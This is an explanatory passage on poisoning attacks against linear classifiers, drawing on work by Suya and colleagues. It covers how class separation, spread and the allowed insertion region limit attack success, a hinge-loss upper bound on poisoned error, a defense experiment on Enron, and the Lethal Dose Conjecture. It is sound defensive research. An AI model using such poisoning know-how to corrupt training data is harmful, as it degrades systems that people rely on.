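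| Class means | σ | Clean error | u needed to reverse the weight | Error with smaller u | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 96.2 | 2.4% | 97.7% |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 87.8 | 16.0% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 26.7 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

A classifier is harder to reverse when the classes are well separated, because the reversed classifier would have a large loss on the clean data. A larger spread makes reversal easier. A larger allowed region does too, since a mislabeled point far from the boundary causes more loss. An actual SVM would respond less abruptly, because it can also shrink its weight.

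For general data, Suya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error under *any* attack. The poisoned model minimizes the total loss on the clean and inserted data, so its total cannot exceed that of the clean model on the same data. For hinge loss, this gives

```
poisoned error ≤ clean loss + ε(1 + size),
```

where ε is the ratio of inserted to clean points and size is the range of the clean model's w·x over the allowed region. If the clean loss is 0.02 and the size is 5, inserting 3 percent can raise the error to at most 20 percent. If the size is 50, the bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

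The ratios in the last two columns of the dataset table measure the same factors along the clean model's weight vector. Separation is the distance between the class averages, and spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Both ratios are far lower for Enron than for the datasets that resisted the attacks. Adult fits this pattern only if the ratios are computed from points that the clean model classifies correctly. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios this way for every dataset.

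They describe this as a correlation, not proof of a cause. The factors are hard to separate with only seven datasets, two of them nearly identical. An experiment with a defense that discards suspicious points suggests that the size of the allowed region explains only part of Enron's weakness. The defense raised the ratio of separation to allowed size from 0.01 to 0.11, about half the value for MNIST digits 1 and 7, but the attack still increased the error by 25.6 percentage points. The defense hardly changed the ratio of separation to spread, which may be why it did not help more.

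For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues point to a different explanation, the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Under this conjecture, the number of changes a dataset of N points can tolerate is proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to classify the target correctly. A target that takes 100 examples to learn would therefore withstand about a tenth as many changes as one that takes ten. The conjecture covers removals and modifications as well as insertions, so it can overstate what an attacker who only inserts points can do. The value of n is also usually unknown.
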